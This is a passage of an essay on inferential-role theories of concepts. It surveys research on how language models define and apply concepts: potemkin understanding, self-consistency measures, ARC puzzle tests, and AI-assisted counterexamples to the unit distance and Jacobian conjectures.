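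The tree also appeared in the activations. Sobotka and colleagues took the activations for each name from a middle layer and used an algorithm to pair the names whose activations were closest, then the closest pairs, and so on. This recovered the original tree perfectly in OLMo 2 1B and almost perfectly in Pythia 160M. Neither result held before the training. The algorithm always produces a tree of this shape, but there are 315 ways to arrange eight names in it, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck.

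By Yetman's conditions, the recovered tree is evidence that the activations carry information about the categories, but not that the model uses it, because the researchers changed the training data but not the activations. The tree also doesn't show that the model has a state for each category. If bisder and ruper have similar activations, that similarity alone may cause what the model learns about one to spread to the other, without a separate state for their shared category. For much the same reason, psychologists could not tell whether people sorted dots using prototypes or stored instances. One test would be to move the activations for "ruper" to another part of the tree and see whether the properties the model expects of a ruper all change together.

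With the same training data, the advantage generally shrank as the Pythia models grew from 70 million weights to 2.8 billion, and it was smaller in OLMo 2 7B than in OLMo 2 1B. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models gain less from grouping things because they can memorise each fact quickly. In support of this, they found that larger Pythia models memorised faster and began to generalise more slowly. The result can't be assumed to hold for the much larger models now in use, because the researchers kept the amount of training data fixed, whereas developers usually increase it with model size. Additional ordinary training beforehand made the advantage larger. Still, the comparison between model sizes shows that a model can know more facts about the members of a category without having a better grasp of the category.

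The learned categories were also fragile. When the researchers removed the invented sentences from training, the models lost both the facts and the advantage within a few hundred steps. When the researchers instead taught a second taxonomy that regrouped the same names, the models' knowledge of the first weakened, but they learned the second less well than models that had never been trained on the first.

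A prompt could also change the grouping without changing the weights. Sobotka and colleagues trained two models, each with about a billion weights, on only the shared properties, then introduced the extra properties in the prompt. The models extended a new property to the closest relative of the thing that had it, so they could apply categories from training to facts they had just read. When prompts grouped the things differently from the training, the models followed the prompt's grouping after enough repetitions.

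Nothing in the world is a bisder or a ruper, so the invented words make this an unusually pure case of inferential role. The prompt may have given the models a different concept of a ruper, or it may only have taught them something new about rupers. The induction advantage would change either way, so to decide between the two, a role theorist would have to say which of the inferences individuate the concept, as she would for the zoologist and the child.

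## Evidence from how language models use concepts

Someone who has the concept HAIKU can usually say that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables, pick one out from a page of short poems, write one about rain, and conclude that a four-line poem is not one. On a role account, these abilities should be consistent with one another because the same state produces them all. If she thinks the middle line has eight syllables, she will define haiku incorrectly, reject genuine ones and write middle lines that are a syllable too long. If a language model defined haiku correctly but kept writing them incorrectly, a role theorist would have some reason to doubt that the same concept produced both. Researchers can look for such inconsistencies in a model's outputs without examining its internals.

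### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the question of why exams work for people. Their answer is that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a few well-chosen questions will expose anyone who misunderstands it. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that gives 1 to every string that is a valid use of the concept and 0 to every other string. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set S of strings such that

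if f is in F, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

Suppose people always take haiku to have either 5-7-5 or 5-8-5 syllables. One genuine haiku is then a keystone, because any person who accepts it must have the correct interpretation. But a model that accepted every three-line poem would also accept this haiku, even though no person interprets haiku that way. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a model's failures "potemkins", after the sham villages of Russian legend. If models can have interpretations that no person would have, an exam that reliably tests people's understanding may not reliably test a model's.

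The researchers used definitions as keystones and chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, including slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples, generate an example that met constraints, and edit an example so that it became or stopped being an instance of the concept. The overall failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing.

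The first figure is the highest only because it is scaled differently. It is twice the proportion of errors, so that a model that guessed, and classified half the examples correctly, would score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified about 27 per cent of the examples. The other two rates are plain proportions, so the models made more mistakes when generating and editing than when classifying.

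A correct definition is also weak evidence of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues concede that we might not credit a student with understanding the quadratic formula until she had applied it a few times. They therefore tried requiring some correct classifications as well as the definition, but models that passed this stricter test did only modestly better on further questions.

The seven models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken, so the rates do not measure what current systems can do. But they show that a system can define concepts almost perfectly and still apply them badly.

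### Whether people have the same gaps

Mancoridis and colleagues inspected the models' failures and judged that people who understood the concepts would not make the same mistakes, but they did not give the tasks to a comparison group of people. Their judgment is convincing for some cases. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not rhyme. The judgment is less convincing for game theory, since an economics student who can define strict dominance may still slip when inventing a game with a given number of players and a given pattern of dominant strategies. It is also less convincing for the psychological biases, where experts labelled posts from an online forum in which people ask whether they are overreacting. Competent people might well disagree about some of those posts.

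There is some evidence that people's concepts stay stable from task to task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated how people organise a set of concepts from the features they listed, their ratings of pairs, and their similarity judgements about groups of three. The three methods gave much the same structure for Dutch and North American participants, but not for the language models of the time. However, the study measured which concepts people treat as alike, and someone could be consistent about that and still apply a definition carelessly.

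People often have the opposite gap, since most of us use "game" and "if" easily but could not define either. A model is trained on many definitions, so its strengths probably differ from ours. Van Duijn and colleagues add that comparisons are often unequal, because researchers may give people instructions and practice trials but give a model only the question. Until someone tests people and current models on the same tasks under similar conditions, we will not know how much of the gap is unique to models.

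### Agreeing with oneself

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that misuse a concept misuse it in the same way each time. They asked models to produce either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query whether the result was an example. They doubled the proportion of disagreements to get an incoherence score, on which 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance. The table shows this score and the failure rates for four of the models.

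| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, failed about half of the editing tasks, but when asked to classify its own examples and non-examples, it almost always gave answers consistent with how it had generated them. Always answering yes would not have produced this result, because it would have misclassified the non-examples. Claude 3.5 failed less often at generating and editing but was much less consistent. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models have conflicting notions of the same idea, which seems right for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o but doubtful for DeepSeek-R1.

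*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended the method to ten models, 491 concepts and twelve tests. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to solve its own question. In another, it gives an example with a list of attributes, then judges whether the example has them. Gemini 2.5 gave the six-yard line in a football stadium as its example, listed attributes such as being clearly marked and strategically important, and then judged that the line did not have all of them.

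Chance agreement differs between tests, so Mancoridis and Hitzig adjusted for it:

adjusted agreement = (C − p) / (1 − p),

where C is the proportion of cases in which the model agrees with itself and p is the proportion expected by chance. Agreement in 80 per cent of cases gives (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6 on a yes-or-no test, but 0.75 on a test with five options. Averaged over the models, the scores ran from −0.08, slightly worse than chance, to 0.91. The lowest was for a test in which a model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then assesses it. The highest was for listing attributes that something lacks.

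GPT-4o showed near-perfect agreement on several of the tests about examples and attributes, although it had been the least coherent model in the earlier study. The two studies used different concepts and prompts, so a single score is probably better evidence of how a model handles a particular task than of its concepts in general.

A model can also be consistent but wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' consistency scores with how often the models repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. After controlling for accuracy on standard medical questions, they found that more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. In their statistical model, a 0.2 increase in consistency score is associated with about 25 per cent higher odds of repeating a mistake.

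The link between consistency and mistakes looks more like the result of a general habit than of firm misconceptions, such as a person might have about haiku. If misconceptions were the cause, we might expect a given model to repeat more mistakes about the concepts it uses most consistently, but Mancoridis and Hitzig found no sign of this within models. The link also became much weaker when they left out the test of incomplete reasoning. A model that endorses an incomplete argument may also fail to mention when a patient needs urgent care, whatever its concept of triage. With only ten models, the association could have other sources.

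A model's general answering habits can easily be mistaken for failures to understand a particular concept. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models to judge definitions from an international standard, some of which they had altered by deleting a phrase or swapping words. Most of the models caught the altered definitions but also rejected many correct ones, sometimes for invented reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to notice a problem and accept the definition anyway. A model could understand a term and still do badly on this test because it is too ready to find fault.

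### Applying a rule ten times

Having read a concept's definition gives no advantage on puzzles with new rules. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 such puzzles around sixteen concepts, including inside and outside, counting, and same and different. One rule might be to recolour whatever lies inside a rectangle. Each puzzle has three worked examples and ten test grids, so it also tests whether a solver can apply a rule consistently once it has found it.

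Mondorf and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 per cent of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent. It did best at finding centres and much worse at counting and comparing things.

Judging by these figures, the model seems to have mastered some rules, missed others, and found partial rules that work for some grids. If it had had the same 63 per cent chance on every grid, independently of the others, it would have solved all ten grids in about 1 per cent of the puzzles, since 0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01, and at least one in nearly all of them. Three examples may be too few for some learners. When Mondorf and colleagues trained a small image-based network on three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten grids in 2 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 58 per cent when they used 24 examples.

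The strongest current models do much better than Qwen3.5-27B on related puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC, OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025, according to François Chollet and colleagues. In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, as verifying a score of 95.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. So the 23 per cent is not a limit on what language models can do. But ARC results commonly count a puzzle as solved if either of two attempts is right, which is more lenient than requiring ten correct applications of one rule.

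*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) gave stronger models tests closer to the potemkin tests. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, had to write a program for each rule, identify which pairs of grids followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and find a possible input for a given output. The models solved between 63 and 89 per cent of 400 public puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five tests on 21 to 58 per cent. On fifty new puzzles, they passed all five on 1 to 8 per cent. Most of the models had little time to reason.

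Passing all five tests is harder than passing any one of them, so some drop was inevitable. But on the public puzzles, the models passed all five between 7 and 19 percentage points more often than they would have if their successes had been independent. The abilities tend to occur together, as a role theorist would expect, though the same pattern would appear if some puzzles were easier on every test.

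### Two conjectures that AI refuted

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with one-unit spacing gives about 2n pairs, because each point has four neighbours and each pair has two members. Shrinking the spacing to a fifth of a unit gives about 6n pairs, because each point then has twelve others one unit away, four along its row and column and eight at the far corners of 3-by-4 rectangles. Erdős used distances that occur in more and more ways as the grid grows, and conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

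In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture by constructing sets of points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ > 0. The points of a grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with numbers from larger systems called algebraic number fields, and used more complex fields as the number of points grew. It used known results about number fields to prove that suitable ones exist.

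In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues (2026) checked and simplified the proof. Thomas Bloom thinks people had missed the construction because finding it took both a serious effort to disprove something most experts believed and a good knowledge of an unrelated field. Timothy Gowers, a co-author, was relieved that the result was a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things until it got lucky. He still called it a milestone and would have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many agents, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro and run without internet access, that later arrived at the same central idea, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain the discovery.

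Even if luck led the model to number fields, it would not explain the proof. Misapplying a concept once usually makes a proof worthless. If a model made an error in one step in a hundred and never noticed, a 300-step proof would be correct only about 5 per cent of the time. The model must therefore have applied its concepts very reliably or caught its own errors, and both count as skill in using them.

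The Jacobian conjecture fell in July 2026. It held that if a polynomial map can be reversed near every point, and so never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, then it can be reversed everywhere. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed a counterexample with a proof checker. They report that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. As the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) writes it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, though with x, y and z for the variables, the map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

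(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output doesn't determine which point it came from. In the last coordinate, for example, the second point gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The Jacobian determinant shows whether a map can be reversed near a point, and here it equals −2 everywhere, so the map satisfies the conjecture's condition. Tao notes that more than a thousand terms must cancel for the determinant to be constant, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find such a map.

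The map is a counterexample to a general claim, like the scalene triangle in Hume's example, but nobody could have recalled such a map because nobody had ever seen one. Both results are also inferences that no text contained, made with concepts that the models had learned largely from text. A store of definitions would not easily explain them. The roles of mathematical concepts consist almost entirely of inferences, but slant rhyme depends on how words sound, and a model trained on text has only indirect evidence about that. The same model could therefore understand NUMBER FIELD well and SLANT RHYME poorly.

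### No concept, a different concept, or a mistake

A model that defines a concept correctly but applies it badly may lack the concept and have only separate mechanisms for defining and classifying. It may instead have a different concept from ours. Or it may have our concept and make mistakes in applying it, as people do.

Linguists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, the expression of that ability on a particular occasion. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a model's failure shows that it lacks an ability only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with its having the ability. Van Duijn and colleagues mention a model that could not answer a test in the required format but still gave a higher probability to the right answer. The warning is fair, but the same reasoning could excuse any failure. Someone who attributes a failure to performance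 should therefore say what interfered and predict that the model will succeed once that interference is removed.

The three explanations make different predictions.

| Evidence | No concept | A different concept | Our concept, imperfectly applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in different tasks | have little in common | fit one alternative rule | depart from the model's own rule, mostly in hard cases |
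| More time or a simpler format | helps little with unfamiliar cases | leaves the same errors | removes many errors |
| A change to the relevant internal state | affects one task | affects all the tasks | affects all the tasks |

Beger and colleagues come closest to testing the first line. They took cases where a model wrote a program that was correct on a puzzle's examples but then failed another test, and checked whether the wrong answer fitted the program. On the public puzzles, it did only 21 per cent of the time. Consistent use of a different rule could explain those errors but not the rest. However, each test began in a fresh conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again from the examples. It may sometimes have chosen another rule the second time, which would be neither a stable misconception nor a slip in applying a rule it still had.

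GPT-4o wrote a bad rhyme but recognised the error, which is consistent with having the concept and applying it imperfectly, though separate mechanisms for writing and checking would produce the same result. DeepSeek-R1's consistent failures seem more like evidence of a different concept, unless the tasks were too hard or the labels were doubtful. Ejaz and colleagues found that more reasoning sometimes led models to abandon a correct judgement.

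When tests disagree, the tests may be at fault. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, examined tests of whether a system can tell which expressions refer to the same thing, such as a name and a later pronoun. Different tests ranked the same systems differently, partly because they used different definitions of the ability. Similarly, Kimi K2.5 was the worst of Beger and colleagues' five models at solving puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five of the other tests nearly twice as often as MiniMax M2.5. Before concluding that a model has one ability but lacks a related one, we need some reason to think that the tests measure related abilities.

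Interventions would help most, but none of the studies above made any. Mondorf and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B's activations grouped puzzles more by operations, such as recolouring or moving, than by concepts, such as inside and outside, but they did not test whether the model used this grouping. Rodriguez and colleagues did change activations in their work on property inheritance, but measured only one kind of answer. A better test would change the state that seems to govern how a model classifies haiku, then check how the model defines haiku, writes them and corrects other people's. If all of these changed to match the new classifications, the same state would help produce them all, and the model's ordinary errors could then show whether its concept was the same as ours. If only the classifications changed, the model would have a mechanism for recognising haiku, but that mechanism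 would not be the concept HAIKU.
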